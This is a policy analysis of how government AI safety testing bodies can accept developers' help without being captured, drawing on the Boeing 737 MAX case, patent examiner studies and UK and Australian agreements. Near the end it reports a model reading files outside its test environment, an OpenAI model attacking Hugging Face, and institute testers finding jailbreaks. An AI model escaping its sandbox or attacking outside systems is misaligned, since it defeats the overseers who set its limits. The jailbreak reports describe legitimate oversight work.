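Testers who can't see how a developer built a model have to ask the developer's engineers. The engineers decide what to mention, and the testers design the evaluation around the answers. If the engineers leave out a weakness, the testers may not test for it, and their report can mislead a minister even though everything in it is true.

Too much information can have a similar effect. In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which companies send an agency so much technical material that officials can't filter it and outsiders can't follow the argument. If a developer sends 5,000 pages two days before a test, it has technically answered a request for information, but a team of five will learn little from them before the test starts.

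The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous such reliance can be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Two 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators linked both crashes to a flight-control program called MCAS.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The inspector general doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious risk, even after some reforms.

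Congressional investigators found that Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA had failed to pass on safety information, Business Jet Traveler reported. One of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not tell the agency. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), but the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA. This happened during the work to return the plane to service, in a flight simulator test of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

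The simulator test is the closest parallel to AI evaluation, because a developer's engineer could bias a test in much the same way by suggesting which prompts to use or which failures to ignore. Secondments carry a related risk, because a seconded engineer may have two employers with opposite interests. An aviation whistleblower told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had been responsible for running engine tests for the FAA while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass them. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21m to settle two cases in which it had allegedly put undue pressure on employees who acted for the FAA, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

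The comparison has limits. The FAA decides whether a plane may carry passengers, and it had handed part of that job to Boeing's staff. A testing body has no such power to hand over, so a biased test would not by itself put a dangerous model on the market. But in Britain and the United States, developers decide when to release a model, so if officials receive a falsely reassuring report, there is no licensing agency to catch the mistake.

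### Shared outlook and social ties

In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators can come to favour an industry without being rewarded for it, which he called "cultural capture". In his account, officials are more open to the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. He expected this to matter most when a question is complex and the evidence can be read in more than one way.

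AI testers and developers' researchers often come from the same universities and sometimes the same teams. When a model does something odd, a tester may accept a former colleague's explanation without asking the follow-up questions they would ask a stranger. Friendship doesn't affect software that checks for a flag, but people still decide how alarming the summary should sound.

The evidence for cultural capture is weaker than the evidence for the effects of payment, because an official who agrees with the industry may be right. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) cites a study of division heads at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. In that study, Randall and Thomas argued that moves between the agency and industry may expose regulators to cultural biases.

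In AI, a shared outlook could also make testers worry too much about some risks. Many safety researchers at developers fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, and testers who share this fear may look hard for signs of catastrophic risk while giving too little attention to fraud.

### Hopes of a later job

A tester who expects to apply for a job at a developer in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it now. The clearest evidence of this bias comes from the US patent office, where examiners often leave for better-paid work at law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) used records of more than a million applications. The office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random within each specialist unit, so they could compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

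Patent examiners who later left granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that hired them. They also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same postal area as their later employer, which suggests that they wanted to please potential employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the patents these examiners granted to their later employers 21–27% less often, a sign that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

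To check whether firms had simply hired examiners who already liked their work, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had studied, since people often take jobs near their old university. Examiners who later left the office granted more patents to firms near their old university, but those who stayed did not. The researchers stress that this pattern does not require a secret deal, because an unspoken understanding would also produce it.

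Earlier studies of finance, which Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise, point in different directions.

| People who moved | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Little sign of capture in comparisons between states or periods |
| SEC lawyers | Law firms that defend companies against the SEC hired the harsher prosecutors |
| Corporate credit-rating analysts | Higher ratings for later employers, but only by about 10% of a standard deviation |
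| Credit analysts in leveraged finance | A bias of about the same size, but more accurate ratings overall |

Frequent moves between government and industry do not prove bias. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that former SEC staff filed 789 notices in five years that they meant to represent outside companies before the agency, but that there was no proof they had done favours in exchange for work.

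Patent examiners and prosecutors may behave differently because their future employers see and value different things. A law firm sees the examiner's name on every letter about its application and benefits from a friendly decision. A prosecutor shows skill by winning hard cases, and defence firms want to hire people with that skill.

An AI tester's position resembles both. Someone who quickly breaks a model's safeguards has shown the skill that developers pay for, so hoping to work for a developer could make a tester stricter. But the same person may not want to write a damaging public report. Perhaps the most likely bias is that testers will test rigorously but understate the problems they find in their reports, although nobody seems to have measured this in AI.

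The temptation is probably greater for AI testers than for patent examiners, because testers can often gain much more by changing jobs. Patent examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000–$104,000, and those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in a law firm. But a safety body can give the scoring and the final report to different people, whereas supervisors at the patent office mostly approve examiners' decisions without much scrutiny.

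### Testing what the donated tools make easy

When a developer donates model credits and software for hacking tests, those tests become almost free for the public body to run. The body runs more of them, its staff become good at them, and its next plan builds on what they already know. It keeps postponing questions that need months of work with human volunteers, such as whether people lose skills when they rely on AI. The public never gets an answer to those questions, even though nobody has suppressed a finding.

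*Brainrot* (2026) argues that loss of skills and addiction are neglected risks of AI, and that current safety priorities rest on company-led initiatives and technical research papers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in the United States, the most common answer. Nine mentioned companies' management of information, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. The interviews record opinions about national policy and don't measure what safety bodies test. A narrow agenda can also have other causes, such as a minister's wishes or the fact that hacking tests are easy to mark with software.

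Donated credits can also distort comparisons, sometimes to the donor's disadvantage. Suppose a body has enough credits to give the donor's model 50 million tokens per attempt but can afford only 10 million for a competitor's model. Because models solve some tasks only with the larger budget, the donor's model might look more dangerous than an equally capable one, and a minister would wrongly conclude that it poses the greater risk.

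### What is known about AI safety bodies

There appears to be little public evidence that developers have changed the work of an AI safety body. None of the main disputes over the British and American bodies in 2026 shows a developer altering a test, a finding or a report. The known facts mostly show that developers have opportunities to influence the bodies, which rely on them for early access to models and for some recruits. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute to punish it for a finding.

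Much of the research on AI and regulatory capture concerns lobbying. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic have both urged federal agencies to develop "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". OpenAI also proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government while warning that state rules could be burdensome. A company would naturally prefer voluntary testing to binding regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge go further and argue that companies use AI safety itself as a defence against oversight. But developers' support for a testing body doesn't show that they control its results, and independent groups such as IFP also want the US centre to receive more funding.

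The UK institute relied on developers for early access, yet it still published its finding that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But outsiders can't compare published reports with the drafts that developers commented on, so the lack of a known case of influence is weak evidence that none occurred.

A report that suits a large developer would not prove that the developer had captured the testing body. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a model of drug approval to examine how large companies could get favourable treatment from an agency they had not captured. In AI testing, a large developer might do well simply because it can spare an engineer to fix faults overnight, such as a formatting error that would make a small company's model fail.

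### The risks of refusing all help

The main argument against refusing all support from developers is that a body also loses its independence if it doesn't understand what it oversees. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing but did not understand MCAS well enough to use that authority. *Law Proofing the Future* describes the same problem in technology policy, where officials who know how little they understand turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer.

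An AI tester's ignorance would usually help the developer, because weak elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. A body that refused all support from developers to protect its reputation could therefore still publish the same kind of reassuring result as a captured body.

The argument has limits, because a developer could use it to justify almost any gift. Help that teaches staff something is safer than help they need every month. If an engineer explains how a model formats its requests to tools, the testers keep that knowledge even if the relationship breaks down, but they lose donated credits when the donor withdraws them. A body can also accept information without agreeing to stay silent about its findings. METR used developers' non-public information for its report on their internal AI agents and still published its warning about rogue deployments.

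A public body therefore has a strong reason to accept help with things that only the developer has, such as an unreleased model or knowledge of how it was trained. It has much less reason to accept computing power and ordinary software, which it can buy.

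## Setting terms for support from developers

A developer can offer a safety body several kinds of help at once, and ministers may accept them all because they also want data centres or cheap software for the civil service. The head of the body then has to set separate terms for each kind of help, because an engineer's explanation of a new model carries different risks from a free computing account.

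### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

On 1 April 2026, Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a memorandum of understanding. One clause of the published text covers work with the country's safety bodies, and most of the others are about the economy (Australian Government, 2026). Anthropic described the deal in warmer terms than those of the text.

| Subject | Text of the memorandum | Anthropic's announcement |
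|---|---|---|
| Work with the Australian institute | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" | Sharing findings on models' abilities and risks; joint safety and security evaluations |
| Early access to models | Not mentioned | Says the deal mirrors those with the US, UK and Japanese institutes, which included early access |
| Data centres | Anthropic will follow the government's expectations for operators | Anthropic is exploring investments in data centres and energy |
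| Help for researchers | Access to Anthropic's infrastructure, with no sum given | A$3m in model credits for four research institutions |
| Public service | Help with training officials and adopting AI | Not mentioned |

The institute can't use the memorandum to hold Anthropic to joint evaluations, because the text doesn't promise any. The institute can quote Anthropic's announcement, which may embarrass the company into keeping its word but gives the institute no right to a particular model. Neither document specifies who would choose the tests or who could publish the results. The institute had no permanent head when Ayres signed, so the head who has to work under these terms probably had little say in them.

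The memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. This wording helps rival bidders but doesn't address informal pressure on the institute. Ayres signed for the department that both hosts the institute and wants the investment. If the institute found a serious flaw in one of Anthropic's models while the company was choosing a site for a data centre, an official could ask the testers to wait a month without giving Anthropic any preference the memorandum rules out.

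The parties may make separate arrangements on particular subjects, so the institute should negotiate its own testing agreement. The agreement should not mention data centres, and the institute's head should sign it.

Britain has combined AI safety with economic growth in the same way. In February 2025 the UK government announced its institute's new name and a growth agreement with Anthropic in a single press release. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) gives the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. It also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer to departments and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

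The British text is better than the Australian one in some respects. It offers the institute something specific and runs for 36 months. Both sides also state that they don't intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in future procurement. But the memorandum is voluntary, and "priority" could mean three weeks or three days before a launch.

### Money

Cash is the most useful gift because a body can spend it on salaries, security or a competitor's models, but this flexibility also makes it the most dangerous gift to depend on. If a developer paid for three of a body's ten testers, those three could lose their jobs after a report that damaged the developer. A testing body should therefore refuse developers' money for its own staff, even if this means leaving posts empty.

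Money for outside researchers is easier to accept, and the UK AI Security Institute has accepted it through its Alignment Project. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund started in July 2025 with over £15m and had £27m by the following February. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian institutes, several charities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12m the new backers brought in. The institute gave no figure for any other company.

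Developers gain research they need without having to do it themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that outside teams can explore ideas where AI companies have no special advantage. It added that its grant did not influence the selection process and only let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted.

OpenAI's assurance is believable for the first round. The fund received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed. It announced the 60 winners at the same time as OpenAI's gift, so it had presumably done most of the selection before the money arrived. The assurance is weaker for the second round, because those applicants knew about the gift. A researcher who hopes to prove that one of OpenAI's safety methods fails might apply elsewhere without the fund ever finding out.

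The fund could limit donors' influence in two other ways. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, was on the project's advisory board from the start, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI was not yet a donor then, and nothing public suggests that the advisers choose which projects to fund. Still, once OpenAI began donating, Kolter should have stepped down or at least stayed out of any discussion of particular grants. The UK government's official page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, says the fund's partners may consider paying for projects above the usual £1m limit. The largest grants could then depend most directly on a donor's wishes, so the same independent panel should approve them without donors present.

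### Model credits

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab is the clearest case of a public project that will rely on donated credits. Alongside the government's £100m, OpenAI will give £100m in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Anthropic will give up to £100m, but that sum also covers model access and technical support, so news reports of "£200m of credits" slightly oversimplify the contributions.

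The money goes to a new, independent non-profit that will use AI to detect diseases and speed up work on vaccines. The UK institute receives none of it. Its share of the same package is £120m of public money, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Whether or not ministers planned it, this is a good division, because the gifts go to a body that only uses the companies' models rather than to the one that judges them.

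The conditions attached to the companies' credits are still unknown. The Cabinet Office did not explain how the companies value the credits, when the credits expire or whether a company can withdraw them. TVN24's Polish news report *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* also noted that the terms had not been given. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that even the government's own £100m has no stated period.

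The suppliers provide two thirds of the lab's resources if their credits are valued at the prices they charge customers. Answering a customer's request presumably costs them less than that. The companies haven't published the difference, so the table assumes for illustration that £1 of credit costs the supplier 30p. It also treats all of the companies' £200m as credits.

| Situation | Total at list price | Suppliers' share | Total at suppliers' cost | Suppliers' share |
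|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both suppliers give £100m | £300m | 67% | £160m | 38% |
| One withdraws at the start | £200m | 50% | £130m | 23% |
| Both withdraw | £100m | 0% | £100m | 0% |

The figures at cost measure the companies' generosity better than the figures at list price. But even at list price, Anthropic's whole gift of £100m (about $134m at the current exchange rate) would be about 1% of one year's spending. CNA reported that the company had more than $12bn in operating expenses last year.

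The suppliers' share of the total can fall while the lab becomes more dependent. If one supplier withdraws, the share falls from 67% to 50%, but the lab loses half of its credits, and replacing them at list price would use up all of its public money. The lab would more likely move the work to the remaining supplier's models and rebuild its software around them. That supplier would then have no competitor inside the lab, and the lab would have strong reason to avoid displeasing it.

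The companies gain publicity, goodwill and a group of scientists who learn to work with their products. They also have good contacts in government. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and used to advise the prime minister on AI, publicly praised the lab. These benefits and contacts are a reason to publish the terms of the companies' support, although there is nothing improper in them.

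A testing body needs far fewer credits than a laboratory does. The Australian institute could spend roughly A$500,000 a year on computing, or about US$347,000 at the exchange rate in Anthropic's announcement. A median run of the UK institute's Zero Energy test cost $168, so the Australian budget would pay for about 2,000 runs of one of the most demanding cyber tests in use. A team of ten couldn't read that many transcripts. The body should buy its credits for commercially available models.

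Unreleased models are an exception, because they have no price and the developer will normally let testers use them for free. The body should record this free use in its access agreement and leave it out of its ordinary computing budget. It should also give every developer's model the same token limit, whoever pays for the tokens.

### Computing power

Donated computing gives testers more freedom than model credits do, because testers can run any open-weight model on it. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers computing worth $50m a year for five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Nvidia said most of this would go to the wider research community and some to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London.

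Nvidia's gift of computing gives it researchers who are used to its chips. Nvidia will also deliver the computing through its British cloud partners, which supports their businesses. The gift will probably bias researchers' choice of subject, because it is only for research on the safety and security of AI agents. That work is important, but a researcher who studies chatbots' effects on teenagers can't use the computing. A similar gift to a testing body would also draw its staff towards open-weight models, because the leading closed models run on their developers' own servers.

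The five-year promise is good because researchers don't have to please Nvidia every year to get the next instalment. But when a gift is measured in dollars, the amount of computing it provides depends on how the donor values an hour of use. The agreement should therefore state the type of chip and the number of hours. It should also prevent the donor from seeing what the testers run, apart from the usage totals needed for billing and security.

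### Tools and training

A developer's testing software can save a new team weeks of work, especially if it works well with the developer's own model. But software that suits one company's model may make a competitor's model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. A company that helps to build a test also learns what scores well on it. Google DeepMind has said it is working with the UK institute on more robust evaluations, so it needs to keep the people doing this work separate from those who train its next model.

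A safety body should accept donated software only if the body's engineers can read the code. They should also try it on models from at least two companies before using it for a published result. These checks might take an engineer two weeks, so a donated tool is rarely worth accepting if Inspect, which is free, already does the same job.

Training is a safer form of support because a company can't take the knowledge back, but it also benefits developers. Anthropic's memorandum with Australia covers training for officials. People who learn to use AI on one company's product may well choose that product when their department buys AI.

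The body can limit this by inviting every main developer to give the same kind of session, recording the sessions and sharing them with other institutes. But it shouldn't let developers teach its staff how to judge results. The UK institute or an experienced private evaluator can teach them that instead.

### Lent staff

An engineer lent by a developer could probably teach a new body more in six months than its staff could learn from any manual. But the engineer would return to the developer knowing how the government tests models and which results worry officials. Companies offered to lend people to the UK institute before it opened, but the more recent British memorandum with Google DeepMind is more cautious. It allows the company to offer engineering expertise to government departments and to the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for public services, but its clause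 on the AI Security Institute doesn't mention lent engineers.

If a safety body does accept secondees from a developer, it needs stricter rules than it has for former employees, because a secondee still works for the company:

- They may build general software, such as logging systems, but they may not design, run, score or write up an evaluation of any developer's model. As with testers who own shares, recusal from one company's models isn't enough.
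- They can't see other companies' unreleased models, secret test questions or draft reports.
- The government pays their salary during the posting, and their employer agrees in writing not to link a bonus or promotion to it.
- A posting lasts no more than six months, and secondees never make up more than one in ten of the technical staff.
- For a year after they go back, they don't represent their employer in its dealings with the body.
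- The body publishes the employer's name, the secondee's role and the dates.

These rules keep the engineer away from elicitation, where the body most needs help. Pay is also an obstacle. The Australian institute's advertised range for research engineers ends at A$173,000, and few engineers at developers would accept that rate for six months. If the developer paid the difference, the secondee would again have two employers.

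A new body should usually turn such secondments down. The engineer the developer names in the access agreement can explain the model and fix faults instead. For longer postings, the body can borrow staff from universities, public laboratories and other governments' institutes.

### Joint research

In December 2025 Google DeepMind extended its work with the UK institute from testing to research. According to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), the company will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two will publish joint reports. The three named subjects are monitoring a model's written reasoning, the effects of AI on people's emotions and wellbeing, and AI's likely impact on the economy.

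The institute gains material that it could not buy, and DeepMind gains help from government scientists and a co-author with a better reputation for neutrality than any company has. The subjects are worthwhile, and research on emotional harm could produce results that a chatbot maker would dislike. But Isaac and Larter wrote that the work on reasoning and on emotional effects would build on the company's earlier research. If an institute followed its partners' interests this way for several years, it might never study a question that no company had thought of first.

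Joint research can also create a conflict of interest in later evaluations. Suppose a government scientist spends a year with DeepMind developing a method for monitoring a model's reasoning, and the company then uses it in Gemini. If the scientist later tests that model for the government, they will in effect be assessing their own work. The safety body should therefore assign such tests to other staff for at least two years after the project ends. In a team of ten, this could exclude the person who understands the method best, though they can still explain it to colleagues.

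The terms should also let the body choose at least half of the research questions, require both sides to write down their methods before they see any results, and allow each side to publish alone if the other objects. Companies may resist the last term because a paper can reveal trade secrets. A 30-day check for trade secrets would address that concern, as long as unflattering results don't count as trade secrets.

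### Lobbying for the body's budget

A developer can help a safety body without giving it anything, by asking legislators to fund it. OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* called for permanent legal status, permanent funding and flexible hiring for the US centre. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposed making the centre the federal government's main institution for the safety of advanced AI.

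In June 2026 Sam Altman took a similar message to Congress. He asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, including for scientists who specialise in cyber security and biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He also asked lawmakers to reject any rule requiring developers to get government approval before a release. A well-funded centre that could test models but not block them would have suited OpenAI well.

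OpenAI had changed its position by September. In the meantime, it had disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that OpenAI was now asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including required evaluations before a model's release.

The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the testing requirement in OpenAI's blueprint is only as strong as the centre's capacity. More money for the centre would therefore make the requirement stricter for OpenAI too, which counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI also has other reasons for its campaign. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems within a single national regime, which would be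 simpler for a developer than a different law in each state.

The campaign had brought the centre little by the summer. Its $10m for fiscal 2026 was no more than it had received in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the centre needed more resources, and members of both parties agreed. This broad support helps protect the centre from becoming beholden to any one supporter.

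If a developer lobbies for a larger budget for a safety body, the body's head may hesitate to publish a harsh report on that developer a week before the budget vote. The body can't stop a developer from lobbying, but it should never ask one to lobby on its behalf, and it should publish a list of its meetings with developers' policy staff. It should also give legislators its own costed budget, because they may otherwise rely on a developer's view of which tests are worth paying for.

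### Model terms and what they cost

A body can turn these precautions into a standard agreement and send it to every company that offers help. Even the more detailed British memorandum with Google DeepMind has no clause on who chooses the tests or who can change a report. The terms in the table would cover both points, but each has drawbacks.

| Term | Cost to the body | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
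| At least three donors, with none giving more than half of all gifts | Months of extra negotiation | All developers prefer mild reports, so three donors may push the same way |
| Gifts go into a pool, and the body decides how to spend it | Smaller gifts | Credits work only on the donor's own models |
| Gifts last at least three years, and a donor can't end them because of a finding | The body may be tied to ageing tools | No company wants to fund an endless critic |
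| Donors don't choose tests or grade results | Some lost expertise | The developer knows best where its model is weak |
| Different people handle partnerships and evaluations | One post, or about A$345,000 a year | A team of 20 is too small to divide |
| The body publishes every agreement, including how the donor valued the gift | Slower talks, and some lost offers | Publication may reveal prices or security arrangements |
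| Before publication, donors may correct only factual errors | More arguments over what counts as a fact | An interpretation can be wrong as well |
| Lent staff stay out of all evaluations | The body gets less use from them | This wastes the people who know the most |
| The body keeps an exit plan and a reserve | Money that sits idle | The reserve could have paid for tests now |

Pooling is the hardest of these to arrange. In the Gujarat pollution trial, a central pool could pay every auditor because it held cash, but a pool of credits for OpenAI's models can't pay for tests of a Google model. The alternative is to ask for cash, which a neutral fund could spend on any company's models. But a company that gives £100m in credits at a real cost of £30m would probably offer no more than £30m in cash. A testing body would still be better off with the cash, because £30m buys a great deal of testing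 and lets the staff treat every developer alike. The biosecurity lab might reasonably prefer the credits, since it doesn't have to compare its donors.

Having several donors mainly protects the body against the loss of one of them. It does little about interests that all developers share. For example, three companies may all dislike a report that calls for stricter rules. Only public money helps with shared interests, so the body should pay for its core staff and main tests from its own budget.

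Developers are barred from choosing tests, but they can still suggest them in writing. The body can publish the suggestions with its report and explain which ones it used, so readers could see whether a company had steered the testers away from a weak point. The testers correct factual errors and log the changes, and a developer that disagrees with their interpretation can add a signed two-page reply to the report. This takes a few days of staff time for each evaluation, but it would let outsiders compare what the testers wrote with what the company wanted.

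A small body can separate partnerships from evaluations without building two departments. One adviser, or an official elsewhere in the ministry, negotiates the gifts and thanks the donors. The head of testing doesn't attend those meetings or know which offers are pending. The separation won't be perfect among 20 people in a shared office, but testers will find it easier to criticise a company if they have never had to ask it for money.

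The exit plan should start with a reserve large enough to replace six months of any donor's help. If OpenAI spread its £100m for the biosecurity lab over five years, or £20m a year, the lab would need a reserve of £10m at list price. That is a tenth of its public funding, which is expensive but possible. A body the size of Australia's that accepted A$2m a year in credits would need A$1m in reserve, twice what it could spend on computing in a year, so the gift would be too big for it. If it could set aside A$250,000, the largest safe gift would be A$500,000 a year.

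Money alone won't let a safety body give up a developer's support if its staff have never practised working without it. Once a year, staff should spend two weeks running their main tests without the developer's credits, software or engineers. They will probably find a program that only one company can repair, or a test that assumes one company's way of calling tools. These problems take a few days to fix while relations with the developer are good, and much longer after a quarrel.

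A new body won't get all nine terms from a company that can have its models tested in London or Washington instead. It should give up the three-year guarantee first, since it can limit the harm from that loss by accepting a smaller gift and keeping a reserve. It should insist on publishing the agreement, keeping donors out of testing and grading, and limiting their corrections to facts. An honest donor loses almost nothing by accepting these three terms, so a company's refusal is a good reason to decline its gift.

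## Judging whether the body is capable and independent

A safety body can have good written agreements with developers and still lack the skill to find a model's flaws or the freedom to report them. To judge whether it has both, a minister, auditor or journalist needs evidence other than official announcements, which mostly list money, staff posts and partnerships. A body can have all three for a year without testing anything.

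### What to count, and how the counts mislead

Evidence of a body's ability comes in four kinds: what it has (inputs), what it produces (outputs), whether its results are correct and new (quality), and what other people did differently because of those results (effects).

| Measure | How it can mislead | A harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Input: filled technical posts | A new job title can turn an adviser into "technical staff" | How many people ran or scored a test in the past three months? |
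| Input: secure computing | Equipment can sit idle while officials approve it | When did outsiders last try to break in? |
| Output: models tested | A quick trial counts the same as a month's work | How many tests, attempts and staff days did each model get? |
| Output: days from access to report | Staff can start the clock late or skip checks | When did testers first log in, and who read the transcripts? |
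| Quality: results others can repeat | The body can offer its easiest results | Can an outsider repeat a test picked at random? |
| Quality: flaws the developer had missed | The developer may have known already | What was on the developer's own list before the test? |
| Effect: safeguards changed | A fix may block one prompt and little else | Did the body attack the fixed version? |
| Effect: decisions informed | Ministers can cite a report to defend a choice they had already made | What did officials plan to do before they read it? |

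The British figures are hard to compare without knowing what each one counts. In his review of 2025, Beaumont counted "dozens" of vulnerabilities from work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from a project that attacked AI agents. These counts don't measure how useful each project was. Newspapers can also get the unit wrong. Eastern Eye reported that 10 of 122 AI systems targeted real websites during the UK institute's failed tests of July 2026, but 122 was the number of test runs, not systems.

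Publication speed is also easy to misread. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, so it can write and clear a report much faster than most government offices. The six days don't show how long the testing took, because they are counted from the announcement rather than from the day the testers got the model. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 is better evidence of testing speed because it came out a week after the model's release, though the institutes had to leave out some of their tests.

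A report produced quickly may lack depth. OpenAI wrote in its document on GPT-6 Astra that the UK institute had not completed some of its tests of whether people could monitor the model, and that limited time had made its analysis less thorough. A body that discloses such limits deserves more trust than one that reports only the tests it finished.

An auditor needs the developer's help to count the flaws that the developer had missed. Before testing starts, the developer could give the auditor a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. After the body reports its findings, the auditor would open the list and count the findings that are not on it. Without such a list, a developer could make a tester it favors look more capable by pretending that known flaws were new to it.

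### Checking the claim about system cards

Developers publish a "system card" with each major model that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Transformer reported that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none found by the US centre. If true, this is useful evidence of testing ability, because a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

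The cards largely support the claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 names the UK institute in four section headings and the US centre in none. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards against misuse. Within a few hours, the institute's staff had a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that made the model answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a complete one.

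OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more striking results from the British institute. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, and it often needed only hours. OpenAI's own automated search for such jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and its best attack completed 10% of the test tasks before OpenAI fixed the weakness. The institute's jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so its staff probably found weaknesses that OpenAI's search had missed. But they had help that a criminal wouldn't get, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from its filters. The card's sections on cyber ability and safeguards don't mention the US centre.

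But the pattern doesn't hold for every recent card, since the one for GPT-5.5, from the spring of 2026, has a section on the US centre's tests of cyber ability. The administration then stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and OpenAI didn't credit the centre in the same part of its July card. This timing fits the rival explanation that the centre kept testing and shared its results privately.

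Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also supports that explanation. It reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Developers also leave some testers unnamed. One unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers. Anthropic disclosed that another saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Either partner could have been the US centre or a private firm, so counting names in system cards can understate a body's work.

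Private sharing would explain why the public sees so few American findings, but it doesn't show that they are as good as the British ones. The public knows the centre's verdict on Fable 5 only from the model's maker. The verdict may be fair, since experts can break even very strong safeguards. But outsiders can't check how hard the centre tried, and effort matters a great deal. The partner that used 30 public jailbreaks and the UK institute both tested the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, and only the institute, which developed its own attack, got past them. A congressional committee could settle the question by reading the centre's reports in private and counting the flaws.

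Even published scores need more detail than the cards provide. GPT-5.5 finished the UK institute's simulated attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts according to its own card, but in two of ten according to GPT-5.6's card. Extra runs or different settings could explain the difference. A reader would need the date and settings of each set of runs to find out.

### Whether findings change what developers do

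Xander Davies of the UK institute told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that companies try to fix the problems his team reports and "actually strengthen their system with us". Three launches in 2026 allow a partial check of that claim.

| Model | What the UK institute found | What the developer did | Whether the institute confirmed a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak, after six hours of expert work | Updated the safeguards several times | No, because a configuration fault in its test version prevented the check |
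| Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single questions, and partial success on longer attacks | Launched while testing continued, and promised to keep improving the safeguards | Not by launch |
| GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Worked to reproduce and fix the ones reported | It expected further testing to find similar ones |

OpenAI clearly responded to the findings. But the institute had not confirmed by launch in any of the three cases that the safeguards would now hold, and none of the cards mentions OpenAI delaying a launch because of a British finding. This partly supports the critics who want mandatory testing.

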